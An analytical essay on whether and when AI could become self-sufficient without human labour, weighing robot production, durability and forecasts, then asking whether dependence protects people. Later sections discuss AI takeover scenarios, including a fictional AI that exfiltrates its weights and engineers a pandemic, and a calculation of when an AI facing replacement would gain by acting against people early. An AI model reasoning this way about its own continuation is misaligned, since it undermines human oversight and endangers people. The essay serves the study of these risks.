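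An AI system could have every skill this requires and still not be self-sufficient. Suppose AI could operate robots well enough to run a power station, but electricity companies still employed people to do it. If everyone died, the grid would probably fail within days or weeks, and the AIs would have only that long to build robots and move them where they were needed. Cotra allows that they might find a creative solution. But self-sufficiency generally depends both on what AI and robots can do and on how widely people have already deployed them.

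She regards this as an advantage of her definition because she expects deployment to follow quickly. AI companies, chipmakers and equipment makers would race to automate their work once they could, since automation would be faster and cheaper. She doubts that regulation, habit or physical bottlenecks would delay the AI industry by more than a couple of years, and suggests that AI companies could take over any stage of the supply chain that lagged.

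Other writers expect new technology to spread more slowly. Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions* notes that personal computers took about 20 years to reach most jobs after becoming invaluable for them. It treats ten years as a naive median for AI, but adds that AI might shorten this by organising its own adoption. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, argues that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work. Both discuss the whole economy, so a shorter delay within the AI industry is plausible. But AI production also depends on mines, ports and electricity companies, and it cannot run without people until the slowest essential stage can.

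### Adequacy, parity and supremacy

Automation can be far advanced in some respects while people remain indispensable. Cotra (2026), in *Six milestones for AI automation*, therefore compares what would happen to a sector's output if it lost all its people with what would happen if it lost all its AI systems. This gives three thresholds:

- **Adequacy:** without people, the machines could still produce something, however little.
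- **Parity:** losing the AI systems would reduce output more than losing the people.
- **Supremacy:** output would rise if the people left, because working with them costs more than they contribute.

Chess has passed the last of these thresholds, because a computer wins more games per dollar without a human partner. The invented figures below show how a chip factory might pass all three. At each stage, output with both people and AI is set to 100.

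| Stage | Output without people | Output without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Before adequacy | 0 | 60 |
| Adequacy | 1 | 40 |
| Parity | 30 | 20 |
| Supremacy | 105 | 2 |

Cotra applies the thresholds to both AI research and AI production, which covers the whole production stack. According to Planned Obsolescence, she expected as of April 2026 that AI research would reach adequacy within a couple of years, and she would not have been very surprised if it already had. Parity might take another couple of years, and supremacy could follow within a year after that. Taken at face value, these estimates put research supremacy at around 2031.

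Production would come later. She expects the AI systems that emerge from automated research to learn new skills, including how to operate robots, mine ore and make chips, from far less data than present systems need. Reaching the production thresholds would then mostly require installing AI in enough places and building enough robots for it to control. By the time AI reached supremacy in production, it would be well past bare self-sufficiency.

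Adequacy in production might already be enough for AI to survive without people, but on a smaller scale. Suppose the industry makes enough chips each year to replace 30% of the working stock, and machines alone could make 1% as many, or 0.3% of today's stock. If 3% of chips fail each year, the stock would shrink to a tenth of its present size, where losses would match output. It could stay at that size as long as the machines kept their output steady, but AI would not meet Cotra's definition until the stock could also grow.

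People probably won't notice when a sector reaches adequacy, because no company would hand over its work to machines that could barely do it. Cotra expects a period in which people still do scattered tasks and no one is sure how replaceable they are.

### Two forecasts

In their 2026 debate, Cotra said she thought self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee gave it less than a 10% chance within twenty years, with a median estimate of fifty years and a 10–20% chance that it never happens.

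Cotra's forecast assumes that companies will automate physical work and software at the same time, while AI becomes much more intelligent. Lee relies mainly on his experience of reporting on robots. About six years earlier, he saw small delivery robots from the company Starship carrying lunches around a university campus. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed about to spread everywhere. The company has grown a great deal since then, but the robots are still uncommon. He suspects that repairs, supervision and thin profits slowed their spread, since they needed no major hardware breakthrough.

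Lee wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years. He and Cotra therefore disagree more about whether there will be enough capable, durable robots for AI to operate than about how intelligent AI will become.

### Hands or brains?

Present-day humanoid robots can walk, dance and pick things up, but few do useful work. Lee attributes much of this to their hands. A human hand has a dense array of touch sensors and can apply just enough force to lift something without crushing it. The roboticist Rodney Brooks has argued that engineers don't yet have sensors that could record the data needed to teach robots this skill. Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, mentioned a reply to Brooks that robots may be able to use other kinds of sensor instead, as self-driving cars use lasers and radar to compensate for cameras that are worse than human eyes. Cotra thinks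 that poor control is the main problem, and that better AI would let robots do more with the hands they already have.

Some evidence supports her. Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that the American company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. In late 2025 the company reported that letting its control model learn from practice more than doubled its speed on some of its hardest tasks and roughly halved the failure rate. The tasks included folding laundry, assembling boxes and making espresso.

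Even so, general-purpose robot control was still at an early stage in late 2026. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), the researcher Ege Erdil expects AI to control robots in simple tasks such as folding laundry at roughly human speed by 2027. Replacing a module deep inside a chip-printing machine is much harder, and success with grippers in a kitchen is weak evidence that grippers would be good enough for that job. The current version of Tesla's humanoid robot, Optimus, has about 50 actuators in each hand, which suggests that Tesla doesn't expect software to make up for simple hands.

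### Wear and repair

A human body can work for decades and heals most small injuries. Lee contrasts this with a robot prototype that might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a battery and need repairs after a few days. If the robot has to go back to the factory every week because an elbow motor has worn out, it won't pay for itself.

Robot prices have already fallen far below the million Lee imagined. In October 2025, the company 1X announced a home humanoid priced at $20,000. Durability now matters more than price. A $20,000 robot that lasts 1,000 hours costs $20 per hour of work, before electricity and repairs, while one that lasts 10,000 hours costs $2.

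Long-term records of humanoids at work are still rare. The American company Figure reported in November 2025 that its robots had run for more than 1,250 hours at a BMW factory in South Carolina, where they loaded over 90,000 metal parts for welding. That is about 31 forty-hour weeks, mostly on one task. The forearm, which packs many moving parts into a small space, was among the parts that failed most. The robots ran much longer than the few days in Lee's example, but this doesn't show that a humanoid can last for years, and the forearm is close to the part he worries about.

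If robots repaired one another, their reliability would also determine how much other work they could do. Suppose each repair takes another robot 10 hours. If each robot breaks down once every 100 hours of work, a tenth of all robot labour goes on repairs. If each breaks down every 10 hours, the robots can do nothing but repair one another, even with unlimited spare parts.

### How many robots could factories make?

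Estimates of how many robots self-sufficient AI would need vary widely. Cotra speaks of millions of bodies for an AI population of reasonable size, while Lee imagines 100 million to a billion robots. He thinks reaching that number would take 10 to 20 years after someone built a prototype with all the necessary abilities.

Denain and Rivière estimate that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025, and that output had been doubling every six months. They distrust this trend because it began from almost nothing, and because most buyers wanted the robots for research or publicity. More established types of robot have grown more slowly:

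| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | 570,000 | About 8 years |
| Drones | 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots, mostly vacuum cleaners | 33 million | 3.5 years |

In November 2026, *Tesla and Amazon are building the workforce a 1921 play imagined* (Alexander, 2026) described Tesla's Optimus as still in early production.

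The tightest limit that Denain and Rivière found is the supply of precision reducers, the gears that make a motor's movement slower and stronger. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and a typical humanoid needs six, so there are enough for at most 500,000 humanoids a year, even if no other industry used any. Humanoid production would reach this limit after five doublings from its 2025 level, or in mid-2028 on the current trend. Better hands would make the shortage worse, since humanoids with as many actuators per hand as Optimus could need three times as many reducers. But reducers are much easier to make than chips and don't require clean rooms.

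They also considered what would happen if robots suddenly became useful enough for demand to surge at the end of 2027. New factories take six to nine months to build in China at best, and usually two years or more in the West. In this scenario, they think humanoid production could clearly reach 1.5–3 million a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5–10 million. More than 15 million would require unusually good luck. Making 10 million a year would take roughly 20 factories the size of Tesla's plant in Texas.

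If output were 5 million in 2030 and doubled every year, the world would have made 155 million humanoids by the end of 2034. Production alone therefore doesn't rule out Cotra's forecast, even on Lee's lower estimate of the number needed. But the calculation assumes that useful humanoids arrive by the end of 2027, that growth doesn't slow and that the robots last for several years. When Cotra asked whether a clear trend of yearly doubling would be worth extrapolating, Lee agreed that costs fall predictably once production takes off, but he doubted that anyone could predict when the robots would become reliable enough for that takeoff to begin.

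### The last 1% of tasks

Lee expects simple, specialised machines to cost less than humanoid robots for most jobs. A robot arm bolted to the floor might do nearly all of a job if a person puts a box of parts beside it. Companies could then expand production for decades with a few people in every building. Many of the remaining jobs are scattered and awkward, such as climbing telephone poles or pulling cables through crawl spaces.

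The last few failures can also take the longest to remove. Lee recalls that Waymo's self-driving software handled about 99% of cases ten years ago, but nobody could predict how long it would take to reach 99.99%. If a product's supply chain has 1,000 steps and machines complete each one unaided 99% of the time, the chance that they complete all of them unaided is about 1 in 23,000. At 99.99% per step, it is about 90%.

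Cotra doesn't think machines will have to master these tasks one at a time. Programmers automated arithmetic and chess separately, but a single kind of AI later learned to write code, hold conversations and answer history questions at about the same time. She expects physical work to follow the same pattern, with general-purpose robots taking over whatever specialised machines leave undone. She also thinks future AI could deal with a new problem by reading textbooks, doing the job badly at first and improving by trial and error.

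If she is right about trial and error, the calculation is too pessimistic, because a failed step would only cause a delay. Machines that could notice and correct their own mistakes would not need to be 99.99% reliable. Robots' ability to recover without human help therefore matters at least as much as how often they succeed at the first attempt.

### Who would pay for it?

Profit gives companies a reason to automate some work, but not necessarily all of it. Lee questions whether workers limit a chip factory's output. If they don't, replacing them would save several thousand salaries without producing many more chips. Cotra and Collier answer that the larger gain would come from building more factories. AI companies already want more chips than TSMC can make, and a shortage of trained workers keeps hampering efforts to bring chipmaking to the United States. Lee agrees that more factories would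 be profitable but suspects that the scarce input is expertise, which robots wouldn't supply.

Rising chip prices would strengthen the incentive to replace human labour. In his newsletter, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark discusses podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's prediction that computing power could become more than ten times as expensive in coming years. Patel expects the increase to be temporary, because robots throughout the supply chain would eventually lower the price towards the cost of raw materials and tools.

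The incentive is much weaker for cheap or rare tasks. If a mine needs one person on site to clear an occasional blockage, and a robot that could do the job costs more than that person's wages, the owner has no reason to buy it. A stack could stay 99% automated for years because automating the last 1% wasn't worth the money. Cotra's forecast requires robots to become cheaper than people at nearly every essential task, unless somebody values independence from human labour for its own sake.

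### Learning skills that nobody wrote down

Chip factories run partly on knowledge that exists only in their workers' heads, and Lee doubts that AI would have it. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this kind of work because automating it would be profitable. She thinks more intelligent systems could work out by experiment whatever they hadn't been trained to do.

Cotra acknowledged in January 2026 that AI is currently weak at learning on the job. Physical Intelligence's results suggest that robots can learn from practice, but a robot can make dozens of espressos a day and see at once whether each one is any good, whereas an advanced chip takes about three months to make. An AI that had to wait for finished chips before adjusting a process could complete only about four rounds of experiments a year. It could run many experiments in each round and learn from measurements along the way,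 but thinking faster would not produce the chips any sooner.

*A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a fictional scenario of future AI development, illustrates how slowly people acquire these skills. It assumes that China is 15 years behind in the machines that print circuits on chips and that, even after making catching up a priority, it advances only twice as fast as ASML did. AI would start from a much better position than a rival country if it had access to ASML's records and staff.

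### Factories that build factories

If machines could do all the work, the number of people would no longer limit how fast industry could grow. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) call the resulting surge in production an "industrial explosion" in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, published by the research organisation Forethought.

Growth could speed up if robots replaced human workers. In a standard economic formula, output is *K*^0.4 × *L*^0.6, where *K* is the stock of machines and buildings and *L* is the amount of labour. If *K* doubles while the number of workers stays the same, output rises by only 32%, because each worker has more machines to look after. If robots supply the labour, factories can double *K* and *L* together, and output doubles too. Growth can then continue at the same pace for as long as materials, energy and land last.

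*The Industrial Explosion*, a 2025 essay by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, divides the process into three stages. AI first directs human workers, which they argue could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. Robots then replace the workers, and the whole system of robots and factories copies itself about once a year, assuming today's physical technology but complete automation of cognitive work. In the last stage, microscopic machines copy themselves within days or weeks.

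Suppose a million robots, with their factories and mines, can build another million in a year, and that the larger fleet keeps up this rate. The table shows how long the fleet would take to reach 100 million robots at different rates of wear.

| Share of robots that wear out each year | Growth per year | Time to reach 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 6.6 years |
| 25% | 75% | 8.2 years |
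| 50% | 50% | 11.4 years |
| All | 0% | Never |

The example assumes that every robot works on making more robots and that the supply of every essential part, including chips, grows at the same rate.

Many economists expect much slower growth. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, Moll and Imas (2026) think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but they call growth above 10% a year extremely unlikely within 10–15 years. They consider 4–5% a more reasonable baseline, and at 4.5% an economy takes almost 16 years to double.

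Their forecast leaves more room for fast growth in robotics than it seems to, because a small industry can double many times before it noticeably affects national figures. An industry that makes up 0.1% of the economy and doubles every year adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth in the first year and about 3 points in the sixth. National growth of 5% would therefore be compatible with several years of rapid doubling in robot production, but not with a decade or more.

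The physicist Kaveh (2026) argues in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that scenarios of a rapid AI takeover neglect physical obstacles. He points out that moving enough material around the world to build a machine civilisation would take a long time, however intelligent the planner. This is a good objection to any plan in which AI duplicates global industry within a few years. It is less effective against Cotra's scenario, in which companies put AI and robots into existing mines and factories.

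### Microscopic replicators

AI might also become self-sufficient without automating today's industry. Cotra imagines superintelligent systems in a data centre directing people and robots in laboratory research that eventually produces tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. In her January essay, she suggests that AI could eventually run inside bacteria-like machines that would replicate within hours from abundant elements such as carbon and oxygen. These machines would need no chip factories. If they made all their own parts, as bacteria do, they would fit Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis better than a network of robots would.

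Growth at this scale could be extremely fast. A bacterium weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If a machine of that weight copied itself every three hours, 60 doublings would take seven and a half days and produce over a tonne of machines. Real bacteria can divide faster in ideal conditions, but they soon run out of food or poison their surroundings with waste. Artificial replicators would face similar limits.

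Bacteria show that microscopic self-replication is possible. To use it for AI, designers would have to combine replication with enough computing power for advanced AI, a way for the machines to communicate and protection against copying errors. Nobody has built anything close to this. Lee thinks that sufficiently intelligent AI would probably find a solution, but that the solution might need a new kind of technology that took decades to develop. He compares robots with aeroplanes, which outperform birds in some respects, although engineers still can't build a machine that matches a bird's efficiency and lands on a branch.

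The disagreement is largely about how much experimentation the research would require. A superintelligence might design in an afternoon what would take people years, but it would still have to wait for cells to grow and reactions to run, and results in biology often surprise experts. Cotra gives no probability for this route, saying only that a very low one is hard to justify. That is reasonable, but the lack of evidence also makes a high probability hard to justify.

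### Forecasts in late 2026

Many forecasts of AI's cognitive abilities shifted to much earlier dates in November 2026, after METR investigated how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that AI capabilities at the company improved about twice as fast from October 2025 to October 2026 as in the previous year, and that METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI.

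She estimates that researchers must work about ten times as fast to double the rate of progress, because progress also depends on things other than their labour. If improving algorithms requires both labour and computing power for experiments, and the two matter equally, tripling the rate of improvement takes about nine times as much labour. Part of the difference between a tenfold gain in labour and a twofold gain in progress is due to a shortage of chips, which AI can't fix just by thinking faster. Work in mines and factories depends even more on equipment, so a similar gain in thinking speed would probably help it less.

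A few days later, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, revised its forecasts in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). It now expects a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. It defines this as roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than all its AI ones. Previously, even the member of the group who expected it soonest gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. Mowshowitz (2026) collects similar revisions in *Quickly, There's No Time*, including one by Patel, who now expects superintelligence by 2030, and notes that many sceptics remain.

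None of these revisions rests on new evidence about robots. The table separates forecasts of cognitive milestones from those that also involve physical work.

| Source | Milestone | Type | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Cognitive | Likely in 2027 |
| Daniel Kokotajlo, in Patel | AI more competent than any human expert | Cognitive | Over 50% before 2029 |
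| Ege Erdil, in Patel | The same | Cognitive | About 20% before 2029 |
| *A 2032 Takeoff Story* | Household robots about as reliable and widespread as Waymo's cars in 2025 | Physical | 2028–2030 |
| Ege Erdil, in Patel | Full automation | Both | Median of 2040 |
| Cotra, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Both | More likely than not by about 2036 |
| Lee, in Cotra and Lee | Self-sufficient AI | Both | Median of about 2076 |

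An older study puts self-sufficiency even further away. In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI*, Yamakawa (2024) listed 21 technologies that AI would need to survive without people, from self-repair to making new hardware, and asked several chatbots to rate the difficulty of each. The resulting estimate was that full independence could take more than a century with the technology of the time, though human help could shorten this considerably. Chatbots in 2024 had no special knowledge of the subject, so their ratings reflect common opinion more than engineering.

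The cognitive forecasts affect the physical ones, because better AI could improve robot control, design more durable parts and plan factories. If superhuman AI researchers arrive in 2027, Lee's median of fifty years will look much too long, unless the physical obstacles remain hard to overcome even with much greater intelligence. But his warning about early success with self-driving cars still applies, and forecasts of AI research can't be used to predict how long a robot's elbow motor will last.

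### What would change the forecasts?

Cotra and Lee largely agree on what to watch over the next two or three years. Both would follow the number of humanoids and the quality of their hands, and Lee would particularly watch their cost and how easy they are to repair. He would move towards Cotra's view if the number of humanoids grew quickly even with poor hands, because people could redesign many machines to suit them, for instance with bigger knobs. Cotra would expect the robot route to take longer if general-purpose robot control stagnated.

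Lee and Cotra interpret specialised robots differently. If robotics advanced rapidly but companies bought few humanoids, Lee would take this as a sign that people were still essential to production. Cotra would count any machine that took over human tasks, and would want to see the number of people needed to sustain AI fall each year. An increase from 95% to 99% automation would therefore encourage Cotra, but Lee also predicts it.

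Records of how often people have to step in would be a better test of their views, particularly if companies kept staff out of a few chip factories or power stations for a month and let robots handle every fault. If the time between necessary human visits grew from days to months at several kinds of site, including mines and repair depots, Cotra's ten years would look realistic. Lee's view would gain support if output per worker kept rising while every site still needed someone to come in each week.

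## Whether dependence on people would protect them

AI may go on needing human labour for less than ten years or for more than fifty, depending on whose forecast is right. Some researchers think people will be safe from AI for as long as it does, because a machine clever enough to threaten humanity would also see that it could not do without them. Richards and colleagues argued this in 2023, soon after leading AI researchers had signed a statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Their reasoning has four steps:

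1. AI systems need people in order to keep existing.
2. A superintelligence would know this.
3. It would want to keep existing.
4. It would therefore try to preserve humanity, as people have reason to preserve the plants that make their oxygen.

They conclude that AI and people are much more likely to develop mutualism, a relationship between species that benefits both, than to compete. They concede that if machines did everything from mining to laying internet cables, a superintelligence might decide that people were a drain on resources. But they expect full automation to take a long time because robots improve more slowly than software, and they call each major step towards it a "natural checkpoint for human intervention". They see similar checkpoints in autonomous weapons and in new data centres, which people have to build.

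Later in 2023, one of the four, Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, and the computer scientist Peter Norvig argued that the leading language models were already generally intelligent, so Agüera y Arcas's confidence does not come from thinking that AI is weak. In his book *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), he treats the merging of once-separate organisms as a main source of complexity in evolution, and people and their technology as a continuation of it. This makes mutualism look normal, but it does not show what a superintelligence would do once it could manage without people.

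The comparison with oxygen is less reassuring than it sounds, because people's need for plants as a group has protected very few individual plants. People have cleared about a third of the world's forests without running short of oxygen, since the air holds enough to last for thousands of years and crops make it too.

### A need that may not last

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in California, think a superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, includes a story in which an AI depends on people for years. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, the AI, called Sable, steals a copy of its own weights and runs it on 2,000 unmonitored processors. Sable's goal is to weaken people before they build a rival AI, but it still needs them to run its data centres, so it designs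 a virus that causes a mild cold and, about a month later, cancer. Only a smaller version of Sable can design the cures, and each patient's cure takes an hour of computing, so Sable can choose whom to save.

A tenth of the world's population dies within six months. Robots fill the empty jobs, and a shrinking number of people run the infrastructure alongside them. Three years after leaving the laboratory, Sable learns to redesign itself, invents microscopic factories and no longer needs people.

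Sable knows that it needs people, wants to continue and preserves the workers it depends on, just as Richards and colleagues would expect. The story shows that people could lose everything even if all the premises of the argument from dependence were true. It is not evidence that any of these events will happen, and Yudkowsky and Soares present only the ending as a prediction.

How long such a period would last is disputed. In Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, Lee notes that Yudkowsky and Soares say no amount of cleverness could predict some products of evolution, yet expect a superintelligence to invent self-replicating factories quickly. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, also doubts that such factories would be easy to develop, especially for an AI only moderately more capable than people. If Lee and Kraus are right,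 people would have more time to notice what was happening, though they would still need to use that time.

*The AI apocalypse myth*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues more bluntly that AIs would be committing "mass suicide" by exterminating humanity, because they depend on people. One commenter replied that Uber needed human drivers and still tried to develop driverless cars. (Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020, so attempts to end a dependence can fail.) The post's author then agreed that AIs would one day stop needing people, but compared them to children, who do not usually murder their parents when they leave home. That may turn out to be right, but the argument now relies on AIs being kind to people rather than depending on them.

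An AI that expected to become independent would have a reason to wait, if waiting were safe. Suppose people replace or retrain it with probability *q* in any year, and it needs *T* more years before it can do without them. If it waits, its chance of becoming independent is (1 − *q*)^*T*. If it acts at once, it must build whatever is missing afterwards, and it succeeds with probability *p*. Acting at once gives it a better chance if *p* exceeds (1 − *q*)^*T*.

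| Yearly chance of replacement | Years to independence | An early attempt is the better gamble if its chance of success exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 5 | 90% |
| 20% | 5 | 33% |
| 20% | 10 | 11% |
| 50% | 5 | 3% |

AI companies usually replace their leading models within a year or so. A model that did not expect its successors to share its goals could not count on still being in use when robots could replace the people it depends on. It might therefore act against people sooner, even with a poor chance of success. This reasoning assumes that the AI weighs risks rationally in pursuit of a fixed goal, which present models may not do. It suggests that dependence protects people least from a system that expects them to switch it off soon. Such a system would probably fail, but it could do a great deal of damage first.

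### Needing some people

No AI system depends on all 8.3 billion people, although Richards and colleagues write that AI depends on "us". Cotra guessed that tens of millions of people sustain today's AI. If the figure is 30 million, and each relies on ten others for food, housing, schooling and so on, AI needs 330 million people, or about 4% of humanity. An AI could keep running without the other 96%, even though they are useful to one another.

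It also does not need the 4% to be free. Being needed protects workers only if they are hard to replace or able to refuse. Sugar planters in the eighteenth-century Caribbean depended on enslaved workers for almost everything, yet many planters worked them to death because they could buy others.

Cotra therefore separates extinction from takeover. AIs would have to be self-sufficient before they killed the last person, or they would be "taking themselves down with us". But they could plausibly take over the world and stay in control while people still did key physical jobs for them. They could also use manipulation or force to get people to build whatever they lacked.

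How hard this would be depends on how many people an AI needs. In the debate with Lee, Cotra said that once the number fell to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced people or willing defectors could be enough. If one person in 100,000 would work for an AI against the rest of humanity, out of conviction or for money, that would be 83,000 people. With the right skills, they could fill 10,000 posts, but they would be almost useless to an AI that needed 30 million workers.

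Workers might not need specialist skills if an AI could guide them. Cotra asked Lee about people wearing head cameras and earpieces through which an AI told them what to do. Lee thought this would become possible at least a decade before robots could do everything people do, but he doubted that people would put up with it and expected the AI to need tens of millions of them. If he is right about the number, workers would have real power for a long time, because that many people are hard to coerce and any of them might sabotage a pump. This is the best evidence that dependence protects people, but it rests on two guesses by people who say they don't know the number.

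### Disasters that do not require survival

Some disasters could happen even if the AI involved had no interest in its own future. Herzog and Herzog (2025), in *Superintelligence*, accept the distinction on which the critics rely, classifying natural intelligence as autopoietic and existing AI as a tool. They see no "Darwinian type of danger" until AI becomes autonomous and self-serving on a sufficient scale. Even so, they say that an AI could resist human input before then, or make mistakes that harm people.

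Richards and colleagues accept the point about mistakes. They warn that AI in an automated nuclear strike system could have drastic consequences, and consider such accidents more likely with a flawed system than with a superintelligent one. A missile-warning program can misread a radar signal even if it depends on people to refuel its generator. Nor would dependence protect people from an AI that helps someone design a pathogen, or from one that can complete its goal within days and has no use for electricity afterwards.

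Dependence offers better protection against harm that builds up slowly. In Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), Soares says that if AIs don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, "we tend to die as a side effect". An AI that needed millions of healthy workers would have a selfish reason to avoid poisoning their water, but only for as long as it needed them.

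### Checkpoints in a competitive economy

The checkpoint argument could still hold despite all these objections, because what an AI would do at the end matters less if people can stop at any stage. But a checkpoint works only if people notice they have reached it, still have the power to stop, and agree to do so.

Kraus gives some reasons to think people might notice the danger. People could have stopped Sable at every obstacle it overcomes, for instance with better security at AI companies and biological laboratories, or by using cheap AI models to read everything a stronger model writes. Job losses, scams and other visible disruption could also alarm the public enough to lead to new rules. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that humanity "isn't great at responding to shocks", but Kraus fairly says this claim would need a book of its own.

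In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their future without any AI seizing it. Companies, governments and cultures serve people fairly well, they say, partly because they need people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions can keep succeeding by their own measures, such as profit or military strength, while responding less and less to what people want.

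Competition makes it hard to stop. Suppose two shipping companies are deciding whether to replace their crews with machines. The numbers are invented and show yearly profits in millions, with company A's first:

| | B keeps its crews | B automates |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps its crews** | 10, 10 | 3, 14 |
| **A automates** | 14, 3 | 8, 8 |

A earns more by automating whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both therefore automate and earn 8 each, though they would have earned 10 each if neither had. Customers get cheaper shipping, so a regulator who wanted to intervene would have to explain why people should pay more. Each step in the supply chain from mine to data centre could be automated in this way, and no single step would seem to be the one at which people lost control of the future.

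Each step also weakens the people who would have to act at the next one. If a government gets most of its revenue from taxes on wages, a general strike can ruin it. If the revenue comes from automated industry, a strike hardly matters. Political scientists have long suspected that oil-rich governments answer less to their citizens for this reason, although they dispute how strong the effect is. People probably have most power at the early checkpoints, when the danger looks remote, and least at the late ones, when it is obvious. Richards and colleagues instead treat the checkpoints as equally good chances to intervene.

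One reply is that people could keep control through ownership and votes. Pensioners and shareholders already live without working because the law protects their claims. If AI systems reliably did what their owners wanted, the owners could tell them to look after everyone else. But most people own little, and laws protect them only as long as institutions enforce those laws. No large economy has yet been able to function without most of its people, so neither view has been directly tested.

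### The best case for mutualism

Of the examples, honeybees fit mutualism best. People are far more powerful than bees and could wipe them out in many places, but they look after bees because bees make honey and pollinate crops, and replacing that work would cost a lot. If bees had been able to worry about early humans, they might have wrongly predicted their own extermination.

But this dependence would protect only the people who were useful to the AI. In the same way, the number of managed honeybee hives in the world has grown since the 1960s, while many wild bee species have declined. *The AI apocalypse myth* uses a closer partnership than that between people and honeybees, comparing an AI that killed people to a human who got rid of mitochondria, the structures that supply cells with energy. Mitochondria have survived for well over a billion years, but they have lost their independence.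 Their ancestors were free-living bacteria that probably had thousands of genes, while human mitochondria have 37 and cannot live outside a cell.

Trade could protect people even if AI surpassed them at everything. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can write 60 engineering reports or repair 6 pumps, and a person can write 1 report or repair 2 pumps. The AI gives up 10 reports for each pump it repairs, while the person gives up half a report. If the AI gives the person 5 reports for each repair, it saves 5 each time, and the person gets 10 reports an hour instead of writing 1. Economists call this comparative advantage. Econlib's *AI and comparative advantage* argues that it will keep people in work because people's time and AI's computing power are both limited.

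People can talk to AI systems, which should make trade easier to arrange than it would be with ants. Replacing the human workforce would also be expensive, since it already exists, feeds itself and heals. At $20,000 each, the billion robots at the top of Lee's range would cost $20 trillion, before repairs. An AI in no great hurry might therefore prefer to pay human workers instead of building robots.

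These are serious arguments, but they assume that the AI has to trade for what it wants from people. *Why comparative advantage does not help horses* points out that nobody needs to trade with people whom they can rob or force to work. *Comparative and absolute advantage in AI* similarly concludes that comparative advantage will make an AI trade with people if they already have guarantees against theft, but that trade adds no security without those guarantees. A commenter on *Comparative advantage and AI* thinks killing people would probably take a superintelligence less time and fewer resources than getting useful mental work out of them.

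Even an honest trade may pay too little to live on. *On comparative advantage and AGI* explains that comparative advantage determines who should do which task, not how much the work earns. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little*, Yudkowsky gives the example of horses, which were sent to the glue factory despite the law of comparative advantage. Horses could still pull carts, but their work was no longer worth their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million around 1915 to about 3 million in 1960.

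People need land, as horses did. A commenter on *AGI will not make labor worthless* argues that if AI could do the same work with fewer resources, it would make more sense to give AI the resources that now keep people alive. The world has about 2,000 square metres of cropland per person. By a rough calculation, a solar farm of that size yields around 20 kilowatts on average, enough to run and cool ten to twenty AI processors. If those processors could produce the equivalent of 40 reports an hour, an AI that gained the equivalent of 10 reports an hour from trading with the person would gain more by taking the land.

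That comparison matters only once processors are plentiful. As long as chips are scarcer than places to put solar panels, an AI would gain very little by taking farmland. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI could have a different motive much earlier, because people who have built one superintelligence might build another, which could be a dangerous rival. Soares also suggests that people keep cows partly because they don't yet know how to turn the same matter into something more useful. On both arguments, being useful would protect people only temporarily.

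Human tastes could preserve some jobs for longer. *What will remain for people to do* lists comparative advantage as one reason work might remain, along with people's preference for things made by humans and their belief that some decisions require human moral judgment. A patient may want a human nurse, and a defendant may want a human judge. But these jobs exist because people want them done by humans and can pay for them, so they wouldn't make an AI need people.

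### Machinery that drifts away from human needs

Mutualism assumes that a superintelligence could choose to keep people alive. Forrest Landry, a philosopher, and Remmelt Ellen, an organiser of AI safety research, think that self-sufficient machinery would eventually kill people whatever the superintelligence chose. They call this "substrate needs convergence", where the substrate is the material the machinery is made of.

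On this argument, a self-sufficient industry would contain a vast number of parts that learned, wore out and changed. Some changes would happen to help parts last longer or spread, and those parts would become more common, much as useful mutations do. Many of these changes would alter the surroundings. For example, metal rusts less in dry air with little oxygen, so a factory whose waste gases displaced oxygen might outlast its neighbours and build more copies of itself. Conditions would gradually shift to suit machines, and people would die as a result. Landry and Ellen hold that no control system could prevent this, because none could predict and correct all the effects of so many machines on the world.

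The speed of such a drift would depend on how fast the machines copied themselves. Suppose a variant starts as one factory for every million ordinary ones and increases 1% faster in each generation. It would match their number after about 1,400 generations. That would take 1,400 years if factories copied themselves once a year, but under six months for microscopic machines that copied themselves every three hours.

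Critics reply, with good reason, that computers can copy a design exactly and check each copy against the original, and that a population without variation does not evolve, as Hintze found with his small models. Landry and Ellen answer that checking the code does not control what happens when physical parts wear and programs learn. That is true, but control does not require predicting everything. A thermostat keeps a room warm without a model of the weather. A system with the goal of protecting people could measure the air, the water and the temperature, and act whenever one of them moved toward a harmful level.

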